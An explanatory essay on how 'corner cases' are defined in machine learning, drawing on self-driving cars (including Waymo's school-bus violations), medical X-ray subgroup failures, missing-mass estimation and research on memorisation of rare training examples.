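Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct output for input $x$, and $\ell(\hat y,y)$ is the loss from answering $\hat y$ when $y$ is correct. The weight $w$ measures how much the case matters, and can depend on the context $c$, such as the distance to the object. The input is a corner case if even the answer $\hat y$ with the lowest expected loss has an expected loss above a chosen threshold $\tau$.

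Suppose every error has a loss of 1, every correct answer has a loss of 0, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5. A pedestrian just in front of the car has a weight of 10 and an error probability of 0.1. The score is $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$, which is above $\tau$, so this is a corner case. A distant sign has a weight of 1 and an error probability of 0.4. Its score is 0.4, which is below $\tau$, so it isn't a corner case, even though an error is four times as likely as for the pedestrian.

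The result depends heavily on the weights. If an engineer gives the pedestrian a weight of 4 instead of 10, the score falls to 0.4 and the situation no longer counts as a corner case. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* objects that the weights are ambiguous and that the score depends on a specific model.

The score also depends on which probabilities are used. With the true values of $p(y\mid x)$, the formula would measure how ambiguous the input is for the best possible model, which may be much better than the one in the car. Nobody knows the true values on the road, so engineers have to use a model's estimates, and the formula then misses errors that the model makes confidently. If the model is 99% sure that the road is clear when a pedestrian is standing there, the estimated score is only $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$.

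A high score also doesn't show that more training data would help. The uncertainty may come from a lack of similar images in the training data, which new examples can fix. But if blur has made a 6 indistinguishable from an 8, more training images won't reveal which digit it is.

### Absence from the training data

The remaining definition ignores both the model's errors and their importance. Under it, an input $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case if and only if its probability under the observed training data is close to zero:

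$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\approx 0$$

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* argues that lists of example scenes cannot cover the variety of situations on the road and don't account for what a particular dataset contains. For example, an earlier work classes traffic jams as anomalies, but BMW and Daimler have systems built to drive cars only in traffic jams.

The definition covers two kinds of corner case. In a semantic corner case, a new sort of object appears in an otherwise familiar scene. The probabilities of the label and of the affected part of the image are near zero, while the probability of the whole image stays above zero. In a covariate corner case, the whole image looks unfamiliar, so $P(x)\approx 0$, but the label occurs in the training data. Cityscapes, a collection of street images, contains neither bad weather nor aeroplanes. For a model trained on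 it, a foggy street would be a covariate corner case and an aeroplane a semantic one.

The conditions for the semantic kind conflict if taken literally. A whole image cannot be more probable than one of its parts, so if the part with the strange animal is extremely improbable, the image must be too. The distinction makes sense if "the whole image" refers to general appearance, such as overall colour and brightness.

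The word "empirical" is also a problem, because the empirical distribution of $n$ different training images gives each of them a probability of $1/n$ and everything else a probability of zero. A new photograph almost never matches a training image exactly, so almost every new photograph would be a corner case. The definition only works with a smoothed density, which spreads some probability from each training image to similar images.

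How far to spread the probability around each training example is a choice. Say three training images have average brightness values of 40, 42 and 50, and a new image has a value of 44. With a bell curve of standard deviation 1 around each training value, the density at 44 is about an eighth of the density at 42, which is low but not near zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the density at 44 is about $10^{-22}$, and the image becomes a corner case. Le Lan and Dinh showed that changing how the inputs are represented can also move the regions of low density.

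Whether an input is a corner case can depend on the model as well as the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* counts a familiar object in an unusual place as a corner case only when the model is sensitive to location.

### Six scenes under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to six scenes with invented figures. The car drives in a city where heavy snow and unlit roads are both rare. Its training images show no snow and no animal like the one in the fifth row, but they include many examples of everything else. For the weighted loss, the table gives the estimated probability of an error multiplied by the weight, and the threshold is again 0.5.

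| Scene | Rare combination | Wrong behaviour | Weighted loss above 0.5 | Near-zero probability in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy snow on an unlit road, which the model handles | Yes | No | No (0.02 × 10 = 0.2) | Yes, covariate |
| Person on an advertising banner, reported as a real pedestrian | No | Yes, if only real people count | No (0.1 × 3 = 0.3) | No |
| Traffic jam, which the model handles | No | No | No (0.01 × 10 = 0.1) | No |
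| Child stepping out from behind a parked car, detected at once | Yes, but not if each value must be rare | No | Yes (0.1 × 10 = 1.0) | No |
| Unknown animal on the road, labelled as a person | No, a single rare value | Yes | Yes (0.4 × 10 = 4.0) | Yes, semantic |
| Blurred distant sign, read correctly by a narrow margin | No | No, unless near misses count | No (0.4 × 1 = 0.4) | No |

None of the scenes qualifies under all four definitions. The unknown animal comes closest, and fails only because it would be an edge case under the British and European glossaries. The banner produces a wrong output but a low weighted loss, because the model has 90% confidence in that output.

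The snow and the child get opposite answers in the last two columns. A perfect detector of images unlike the training data would flag the snow, which the model handles, but not the child, who would worry a driver far more. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* recognises this difficulty and treats scenes in which the camera cannot yet see the hazard as a separate case. A careful driver slows down near parked cars because they know from experience that a child might appear, even though the current image doesn't show one.

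### When a corner case stops being one

Under a behavioural definition, whether a scene is a corner case depends on how the system handles it, so a scene can become a corner case or stop being one without changing. By this definition, stopped school buses became corner cases when Waymo's cars began to drive past them, and they would stop being corner cases if the fault were fixed.

Retraining also changes which inputs count as corner cases. Pei and colleagues retrained models on the difficult inputs their program had generated, and accuracy improved by up to 3%. An input that a retrained model gets right is no longer a corner case for that model, but the model may make new errors on other inputs. A team that keeps testing with the old list of corner cases will see steady progress and learn little about the new errors. Koopman and colleagues describe a similar problem in simulation, known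 as the pesticide paradox. If engineers fix a system until it passes a set of tests, it is free only of the bugs that those tests can find.

Under the definition based on training data, an input can stop being a corner case even though the model still gets it wrong. For example, if a team adds several thousand foggy images to its training set, fog is no longer a corner case, even if the retrained model still overlooks pedestrians in fog. Retraining doesn't change which combinations are rare, but moving the fleet to another city or a change of season does.

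A company that claims to have halved its number of corner cases might therefore have built a better model, but it might also have added images to the training set, moved its cars to a sunnier area or lowered some relevance weights.

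## Whether failures require rare inputs

Engineers who look for failures only among rare inputs assume that a failure needs a rare input. The argument against this assumption runs as follows:

1. Whether a kind of input is rare depends only on how often it occurs under a stated distribution.
2. Whether a model fails on an input depends on what that particular model outputs and on what the correct output is.
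3. Models handle some rare kinds of input correctly and make errors on some frequent ones.
4. So rarity does not imply failure, and failure does not imply rarity.

The third premise is enough for the proof, because one counterexample to each implication refutes it. The other two premises explain why we should expect such counterexamples. The argument shows only that the link between rarity and failure has exceptions. The two may still be strongly correlated, since a kind of input that seldom appears in the training data has little influence on what the model learns.

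Whether corner cases must be rare depends on the definition. If a corner case is an input that produces wrong behaviour, it need not be rare. If it is a rare combination of conditions, as in the British vocabulary, it is rare by definition. Under the definition based on training data, a corner case is always rare in that data but may be common on the road.

Models clearly handle some rare inputs. For example, the car stopped safely for the woman chasing a duck. Errors on frequent inputs need closer examination, because a critic can always reply that the inputs were unusual in some way that nobody noticed.

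### X-rays where the commoner group did worse

Medical imaging offers good measurements because a radiologist can sort test images into subgroups and engineers can then check each one separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues did this for three X-ray models in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subsets within a class, such as solid and subsolid tumours under the label "lung cancer".

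They expected four things to make a model do badly on a subgroup: low prevalence, inaccurate labels, subtle visual signs, and spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the disease in the data without being a sign of it. For hip fractures they report sensitivity, the share of fractures the model finds. For the other two tasks they report the ROC AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

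| Task | Subgroup | Prevalence | Subgroup result | Whole task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hip fracture | Cervical | 13% | 0.911 sensitivity | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | 0.900 sensitivity | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtrochanteric | 5% | 0.957 sensitivity | 0.981 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Hardware | 11% | 0.98 AUC | 0.91 |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative disease | 43% | 0.76 AUC | 0.91 |
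| Collapsed lung | With chest drain | 80% | 0.94 AUC | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung | Without chest drain | 20% | 0.77 AUC | 0.87 |

The hip-fracture results give some support to the idea that scarcity matters. The model did significantly worse on cervical fractures than on the whole task, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute this to low prevalence. But it found a larger share of the subtrochanteric fractures, which were rarer still. There were only 29 of these, so one more miss would have lowered that share by more than three percentage points.

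A model can do worse on common inputs than on rarer ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 bone and joint cases labelled only as normal or abnormal, and tested it on 714 more. Images that contained hardware were fairly rare, but the network was nearly perfect on them because hardware is easy to see. It did much worse on degenerative joint disease, which was about four times as common. The visual signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of cases of the disease as abnormal, compared with 85% for hardware and 92% for fractures.

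More data may not make up for wrong labels. If the mistakes are random and affect fewer than half the labels, a model with enough examples can still learn the right answer, because most of the labels are correct. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect a more systematic cause, which is that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. If radiologists regularly leave out mild wear, the model will learn that mild wear is normal, and another 10,000 images labelled the same way will only reinforce this. The researchers add that these errors probably matter little to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

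The lung results are more worrying. An untreated pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be fatal, and the usual treatment is a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no drain. The model had apparently learned to use drains as a shortcut, a feature that gives good results on the training data but isn't what the developers wanted it to learn. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time for images with drains and 60% of the time for those without.

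Scarcity alone does not explain this failure, although patients without drains were a minority of the pneumothorax cases. Erasing the drains from all the training images would leave the number of untreated patients the same, but the model could no longer use the shortcut and would have to rely on the lungs. Patients without drains may also become the majority when the model is in use. A doctor who wants help finding new cases will mostly examine them, since a drain means that another doctor has already found the problem.

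The results from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues refute the claim that poor performance requires a rare subgroup. They don't show how much each cause contributes to poor performance, because the subgroups differ in several ways at once and the researchers did not vary prevalence while keeping everything else fixed.

Such subgroups are hard to find without a radiologist. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping the test images automatically by the features that the network had computed. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. For the bone and joint images, the two groups contained almost the same proportions of hardware and of degenerative disease. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reviews later research and reports that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in subgroups where the model relies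 on shortcuts, such as artefacts of a particular site. Developers can't always identify these subgroups from the records they have.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) cites earlier evidence that subtle changes in how a machine takes an image can lower accuracy without triggering detectors that flag unusual images by their distance from the training data.

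### Ambiguous inputs and deliberate changes

Some inputs don't contain enough information for a reliable answer. Suppose a model has to predict from one camera frame whether a pedestrian at the kerb will cross within two seconds. If 70% of the people who look exactly like this cross and 30% wait, the best prediction is always "will cross", which is wrong 30% of the time. In general, the lowest possible error rate on an input $x$ is

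$$1-\max_y p(y\mid x)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct output. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. A million more frames of pedestrians at kerbs would give a better estimate of the 70% but leave the 30% as it is. Different information might reduce it, such as earlier frames that show where the person was walking. Pedestrians at kerbs are among the commonest sights in a city, so this is a clear case of errors on frequent inputs.

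Adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to make a model fail, are a less clear case. Imagine a simple model that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens the others by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2. A total of 1.5 becomes −0.5, and the model no longer reports the pedestrian. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.02. Deep networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

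An adversarially altered image of a pedestrian looks ordinary to a person, but camera noise would practically never produce the same pattern of changes. Such an image is therefore extremely rare until somebody attacks the system, and the attacker can then present it as often as they like. Adversarial changes show that a model can fail on an input very close to a familiar one, but they are weak evidence that models fail on inputs that occur often without an attack.

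### Stopped school buses in Austin

Waymo's driving system, which is in daily use, has had trouble with school buses. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo vehicles passing illegally 19 times between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

The federal investigation followed an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, waited, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

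On 30 October, Waymo decided to change the software outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the update between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 violations, which averaged 1.5 a week, had come after a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Waymo was still installing the update on 14 November, so these five violations don't prove that it failed.

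The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November a NHTSA official asked whether the company would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend its service. It said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall it filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles and involved no further repair because they all already had the update.

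The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports 24 in Austin by mid-January 2026, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports 25 tickets by 9 March. One of the January violations resulted from the remote assistant's wrong answer. According to the NTSB, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for that bus, and four others drove past before the assistant replied.

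Waymo and the district also tried to collect more data in a four-hour session, for which the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two cars. School Transportation News quotes a district official as saying that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. Koopman cites a Wired report of 29 March 2026, whose headline calls the attempt a failure, as evidence that retraining does not always remove a fault. This is weak evidence, because four hours with seven buses produces little data, and the later violations may have involved software that did not yet use it.

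*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that on the Friday before 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked. The investigation, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles and is meant to establish what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says that most incidents came after the update. But 19 of the 25 Austin tickets date from before the installation was complete, so the agency is presumably counting incidents elsewhere or ones that led to no ticket. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

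The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one recall concerned cars entering closed motorway lanes, in what the company called unusual circumstances. The other concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand.

If Waymo's explanation of the school-bus fault is correct, the case strongly supports the second premise. The company says the behaviour appeared only with the software release of 20 August. On that account, the number of failures changed with the system, while school buses stayed about as common as before.

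In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts this explanation. Waymo described cars that stopped or slowed down and then moved off again, but he says that in many of the videos the car does not visibly slow down. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. Some of the failures may therefore have had other causes, possibly including scarce training data. Koopman himself speculates that Waymo has moved to end-to-end learning, in which one large learned function replaces many separate parts, and that such systems are harder to correct.

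The failures were also probably a small share of the encounters. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week across all its cities, whereas Austin recorded one or two violations a week. Nobody outside the company can work out the true rate, because many buses elsewhere may have no cameras. A critic can still argue that the encounters that went wrong were unusual in some way.

### The claim that every mistake reveals a gap in training

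In his essay on edge cases, Koopman builds this argument into his definition of the term. In 2019, he and his co-authors had used "edge case" only for rare situations that the normal design process had missed. In the essay, he uses it for any situation that the training data under-represents or lacks, even if it is common on the road. He claims that a self-driving car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has "by definition encountered an edge case", because it was not trained sufficiently on that situation.

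Koopman therefore agrees that failures don't require inputs that are rare in the world. He claims that they require inputs that are rare in the training data, or at least too rare. He acknowledges in a note that some people might object, but believes their objections are really about whether the training can be improved.

The claim is circular as it stands. If the mistake is the evidence that training was insufficient, no mistake could count against the claim. To test it, engineers would have to measure how well the training data covers a situation before looking at the errors, for instance by counting examples of each kind.

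The bone and joint images allow a rough test, because the subgroups correspond to medical findings and not to the model's errors. Degenerative disease had a prevalence of 43% and hardware 11%. One might defend Koopman's claim by counting only the examples with correct labels. If the training images had the same proportions, correctly labelled examples of degenerative disease made up $0.43 \times 0.60$, or about 26%, of them, and those of hardware $0.11 \times 0.85$, or about 9%. The network would have had nearly three times as many correctly labelled examples of the disease, yet it did far worse on it.

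The defender can reasonably reply that a model needs more examples to recognise a subtle disease than a metal screw. But "under-represented" then means that more examples would help, not that the input is rare. This version of the claim can be tested, and the pedestrians at the kerb are a counterexample, because no number of additional frames would remove those errors.

A critic can also make failures look rare by describing them in enough detail. Stopped school buses are common, but a stopped school bus with its crossing arm out, approached from a side street on its right, is much less common, and a few more details would single out the Atlanta incident. Encounters that went well can be made to look rare in the same way, so anyone who examines only the errors will wrongly conclude that strange inputs cause them. To make a fair comparison, a researcher would define the categories of input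 first and then check whether the rare ones have a higher error rate.

The exception for equipment defects causes another difficulty. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA lists the driving software as the defective equipment. If a software fault counts as an equipment defect, Koopman's definition does not apply to the school-bus failures. If it doesn't count, then under the definition the failures result from insufficient training, even though Waymo traces them to a conflict between a rule about priority vehicles and a new prediction method. A lack of bus recordings did not create that conflict, although more recordings might have masked it.

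Koopman is right that the training data matters more than what an observer finds unusual. His team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Such clothing is common on the street, so a list of rare scenes would probably not have included it. He also shows how ordinary elements can combine to change the correct behaviour. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks like a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a movable pole, but in the second case the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

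For Koopman, "edge case" describes a gap that the company has to close, however rarely the situation occurs. Companies and their supporters therefore cannot use the term, as they sometimes do, to suggest that an embarrassing incident does not matter much. When a learned function fails, a gap in the training data is a sensible first guess, provided that engineers check it by adding correctly labelled examples and measuring whether errors decrease.

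### How many errors come from rare inputs

A model may fail much more often on rare inputs than on ordinary ones and still make most of its errors on ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of a model's inputs are rare, and it gets 60% of these wrong but only 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it makes 600 errors on the 1,000 rare ones and 1,980 on the other 99,000. Its error rate is 30 times as high on rare inputs, yet they account for only about 23% of its errors.

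The general formula is

$$P(\text{rare}\mid\text{error})=\frac{q\,e_r}{q\,e_r+(1-q)\,e_o}$$

where $q$ is the share of inputs that are rare, and $e_r$ and $e_o$ are the error rates on rare and ordinary inputs. With the other figures unchanged, a model that got every rare input wrong would make 1,000 errors on them, which is still only about 34% of its total.

The result depends heavily on the model's error rate on ordinary inputs. If engineers reduce that rate from 2% to 0.2% and change nothing else, ordinary inputs produce 198 errors and rare ones still produce 600, which is now about 75% of all errors. Most of the remaining errors in a mature system may therefore involve rare inputs, but a team with a weaker system would be wrong to assume the same.

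At the original error rates, even a perfect detector of rare inputs would miss most errors. It would flag all 1,000 rare inputs and nothing else, so its precision as a detector of errors would be 60%. Its recall would be only 23%, because it would miss all 1,980 errors on ordinary inputs.

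## When rare data challenges a learned function

The last calculation assumed that the model does much worse on rare inputs than on ordinary ones. Many models do, but scarcity causes errors in several ways, and some rare inputs cause no trouble. In *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues mention failures from "insufficient model knowledge caused by incomplete training data". The data might contain no example of a kind of input, or only one. It might also contain every condition separately but never the combination a car meets on the road. Engineers need to know which gap they have, because fixing some gaps with more recordings costs much less than fixing others.

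### Kinds that are missing altogether

Suppose a fleet has recorded a million scenes and engineers have sorted them into kinds. They want to know how likely the next scene is to belong to a kind they have never recorded. Nobody can count kinds that nobody has seen, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of samples, $n$:

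$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 20,000 kinds appear exactly once in the million scenes, the estimated chance that the next scene is of a new kind is 2%. This is because a scene picked at random from the collection is new to the other 999,999 only if its kind appeared once, and that is true of 20,000 scenes in the million. More formally, if kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, the chance that it is absent from $n$ samples and then turns up next is $p_k(1-p_k)^n$, and the sum of this over all kinds is the chance that the next scene is new. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the expected value of $f_1/n$ is the sum over all kinds of $p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_k$, which is very close to 1 for any rare kind.

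The estimate is accurate for large samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is at most about $0.62/n$ for $n$ samples. With a million samples, the typical error is below 0.1 percentage points.

This accuracy requires independent samples, and video frames are not independent. If a car films a man on stilts for ten seconds at ten frames a second, he appears in 100 frames, so he is not counted as a kind seen once. An engineer who counts frames will therefore underestimate the share of missing kinds, and should count separate encounters instead. The estimate also does not apply to a city where the fleet has never driven.

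The result, like rarity, depends on how finely engineers divide scenes into kinds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the estimate to kinds with fewer than some minimum number of examples. They cut motion data from two people wearing sensors into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of the probability was in kinds with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the agreement as a sign that the problem is general. But any small dataset divided into many kinds would probably give a high figure.

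Pal and colleagues also split a model's accuracy into two parts, where $B$ is the share of inputs from poorly covered kinds:

$$\text{Acc} = (1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{covered}} + B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{poorly covered}}$$

What they call a ceiling on accuracy limits it only if the model does badly on the poorly covered kinds of input. If these inputs make up 2% of the total ($B$ = 2%) and the model is 99% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 98.0% if it gets half of the poorly covered inputs right, and 99.0% if it gets 97% of them right. Good–Turing estimates how often new kinds will arrive, but measuring how much harm they do requires testing the model on them.

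### Kinds seen only once

Examples that appear only once, which Good–Turing estimation counts, also matter in training. If a dataset contains one photograph of a bird from an unusual angle, the model may have to memorise its label to classify it correctly. Statisticians traditionally regarded such memorisation as a fault, because a model that memorises mistakes and oddities usually does worse on new data.

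Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning sometimes requires it. He defines memorisation by comparing models trained with and without an example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr[h_{-i}(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a model trained on the whole dataset and $h_{-i}$ is one trained without example $i$. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If 95% of models get the example right when trained on it and 20% get it right when trained without it, the example's memorisation value is 0.75.

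His argument treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds in flight or birds half hidden by leaves. A subpopulation with only one example out of $n$ might have a frequency of about $1/n$, in which case it will probably appear again, or it might be far rarer and have been sampled by luck. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Memorising the label lowers the error by about $1/n$ in the first case and makes almost no difference in the second, so the best policy is to memorise every such label. Even a wrong label can be worth fitting if there is no better evidence about that subpopulation.

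How much accuracy a learner loses by not memorising depends on how much of the data lies in the long tail, the many subpopulations that are each rare. Feldman calculates this loss for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

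This result assumes that a learner cannot predict the label of a subpopulation before seeing an example of it. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar species of bird, but much less so for a familiar car in an unusual shade of green.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

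About 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a single training image had a large effect on accuracy for a particular test image of the same class. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. The pairs involved 2.9% of the test set, and most of the affected test images depended on just one training image.

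These results support the mechanism but suggest that it accounts for a modest part of accuracy on ImageNet. Memorisation mattered much less for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variation between images and thousands of examples per class. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation can harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

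Engineers may limit memorisation to protect the privacy of people in the data or to make a model smaller. Feldman argues that this can reduce accuracy more on infrequent groups than on common ones. A team that compresses a model to fit a car's computer should therefore measure its accuracy on rare kinds of input again, even if its average accuracy has hardly changed.

### Little weight in the average loss

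Whether a rare kind's small weight in the average loss causes errors depends on whether the model can treat that kind separately.

Imagine a model that predicts how far a car needs to brake from a given speed. On a dry road the answer is 20 metres, and on ice it is 60 metres. One example in a thousand comes from an icy road. If nothing in the input reveals the ice, the model has to give one answer for both, and the answer with the lowest average squared error is the mean:

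$$0.999 \times 20 + 0.001 \times 60 = 20.04$$

The model is almost exactly right on dry roads and 40 metres short on ice. Engineers often respond by giving rare examples more weight. If they multiply the weight of the icy examples by 999, its prediction becomes 40 metres, which is 20 metres wrong on both surfaces.

If the input includes a reliable sign of ice and the model has a separate parameter for icy roads, the model can fit both distances exactly, and the low weight on icy examples only slows training. With the plain step-by-step procedure, the icy parameter moves a thousand times more slowly than it would if every example came from an icy road. Training may stop before the parameter reaches the right value, so in this case extra weight on icy examples helps without harming the predictions for dry roads.

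*A-Eye* reports an experiment that changed the share of difficult scenes in a training set without changing its size. Two people shared control of a car in a driving simulator. One saw only the output of a network that labels each pixel of the camera image, and the other saw the original scene and intervened when the first was about to do something dangerous. The researchers replaced some ordinary scenes in the training set with scenes from these interventions. They also trained a network on data with extra pedestrians but no dangerous scenes, to separate the effects of the two.

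They measured the overlap between the pixels that each network labelled as pedestrian and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In dangerous test scenes, the overlap was 0.46 for the network trained on ordinary data, 0.54 for the one trained with extra pedestrians and 0.57 for the one trained with dangerous scenes. So about three quarters of the improvement came from having more pedestrians. In ordinary test scenes, the network trained with extra pedestrians did best. In a further round of simulated driving, the network trained with dangerous scenes went about 14 km between interventions, compared with about 8 km for the other two. That comparison rests on only 45 interventions, all in simulation.

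### Combinations of familiar conditions

A dataset can contain many examples of every condition and still lack a combination of them. Suppose heavy rain, roadworks, a tram, a cyclist and a loose dog each appear independently in 5% of frames. In a million frames, each condition appears about 50,000 times and each pair about 2,500 times. The probability of all five appearing together is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million, which gives an average of about 0.3 such frames per million. The chance that the dataset has none is about 73%. A fleet that later processes a billion frames will encounter the combination about 310 times.

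Real conditions are seldom independent. Cyclists may stay at home in heavy rain, which makes the combination rarer than independence would predict, while roadworks and trams may coincide more often because they share the same streets. Engineers can correct for this by counting pairs, but they usually have too little data to do the same for five conditions at once.

A missing combination is harmless if the model can assemble the right answer from its parts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows when this works in a simple mathematical model, where each feature of an input adds a fixed amount to the correct output and few inputs contain more than one rare feature. A learner can then work out the effect of a rare feature from a single example by subtraction. For example, a shopper who knows that apples cost £1 and pears £2 can tell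 from a bill of £8 for an apple, a pear and a mango that the mango costs £5. The shopper can then price a mango with any other fruit whose price they know, even if they have never bought the two together. Random errors in the labels carry over into the estimated effects, and they add up when an input combines several rare features.

They then tested neural networks on a task where the input is three small images and the correct output is the sum of their values. Ten of the images were characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, each of which appeared only once in training. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. The networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer onwards had a test loss of 23, although its training loss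 was also close to zero.

So both networks had fitted the rare examples, but they differed in whether they could reuse them. When Zhou and colleagues used a training penalty that discouraged memorisation, the networks that processed the images separately did several times worse on the new combinations. The experiment suits composition unusually well because the value of one image never depends on the others. On the road, the meaning of one thing often depends on what else is present. For example, a green light means that the car may go, unless a police officer in the junction is signalling it to stop.

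### When scarcity does little harm

Scarcity matters little when a rare input shares its structure with common ones. A bus painted for a festival has the same outline, wheels and movement as any other bus, so a model that relies on these features will recognise it, while one that relies on the usual colour of the city's buses will not. Engineers can find out whether a model relies on colour by repainting the buses in test images and seeing whether the output changes, but not by counting the festival buses in the data.

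Rarity also matters little when engineers can make the missing examples. Augmentation alters existing examples in ways that leave the correct output unchanged, such as mirroring or darkening an image. Simulation creates whole scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage. Both methods cover only what somebody thought of, and they work only as far as the artificial examples resemble real ones. Drawing a uniform grey layer over an image teaches a model little about real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

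Finally, a rare input may need the same output as a common one. A car that detects something in the road can stop without recognising that it is the woman chasing a duck. Ed Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in 2026 that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with strange objects, such as a disco ball carried by a pedestrian, but that unusual human behaviour is harder. He gave no figures, but the distinction makes sense, because a car can respond to most strange objects by avoiding them, while strange behaviour may require it to do something it seldom does.

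### Rare objects and hard objects

More data will fix an error only if scarcity caused it. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Waymo's public recordings. The paper calls an object rare if the model is uncertain about it because the training data contains too few similar objects, and hard if the sensors don't provide enough information about it. For example, an oddly shaped trailer nearby is rare, while an ordinary car almost hidden behind a wall is hard.

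Their detector finds vehicles using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They trained it on a tenth of the recordings and treated the rest as unlabelled. The task was to choose about 3% of the remaining vehicles for people to label, so that the retrained detector would improve as much as possible.

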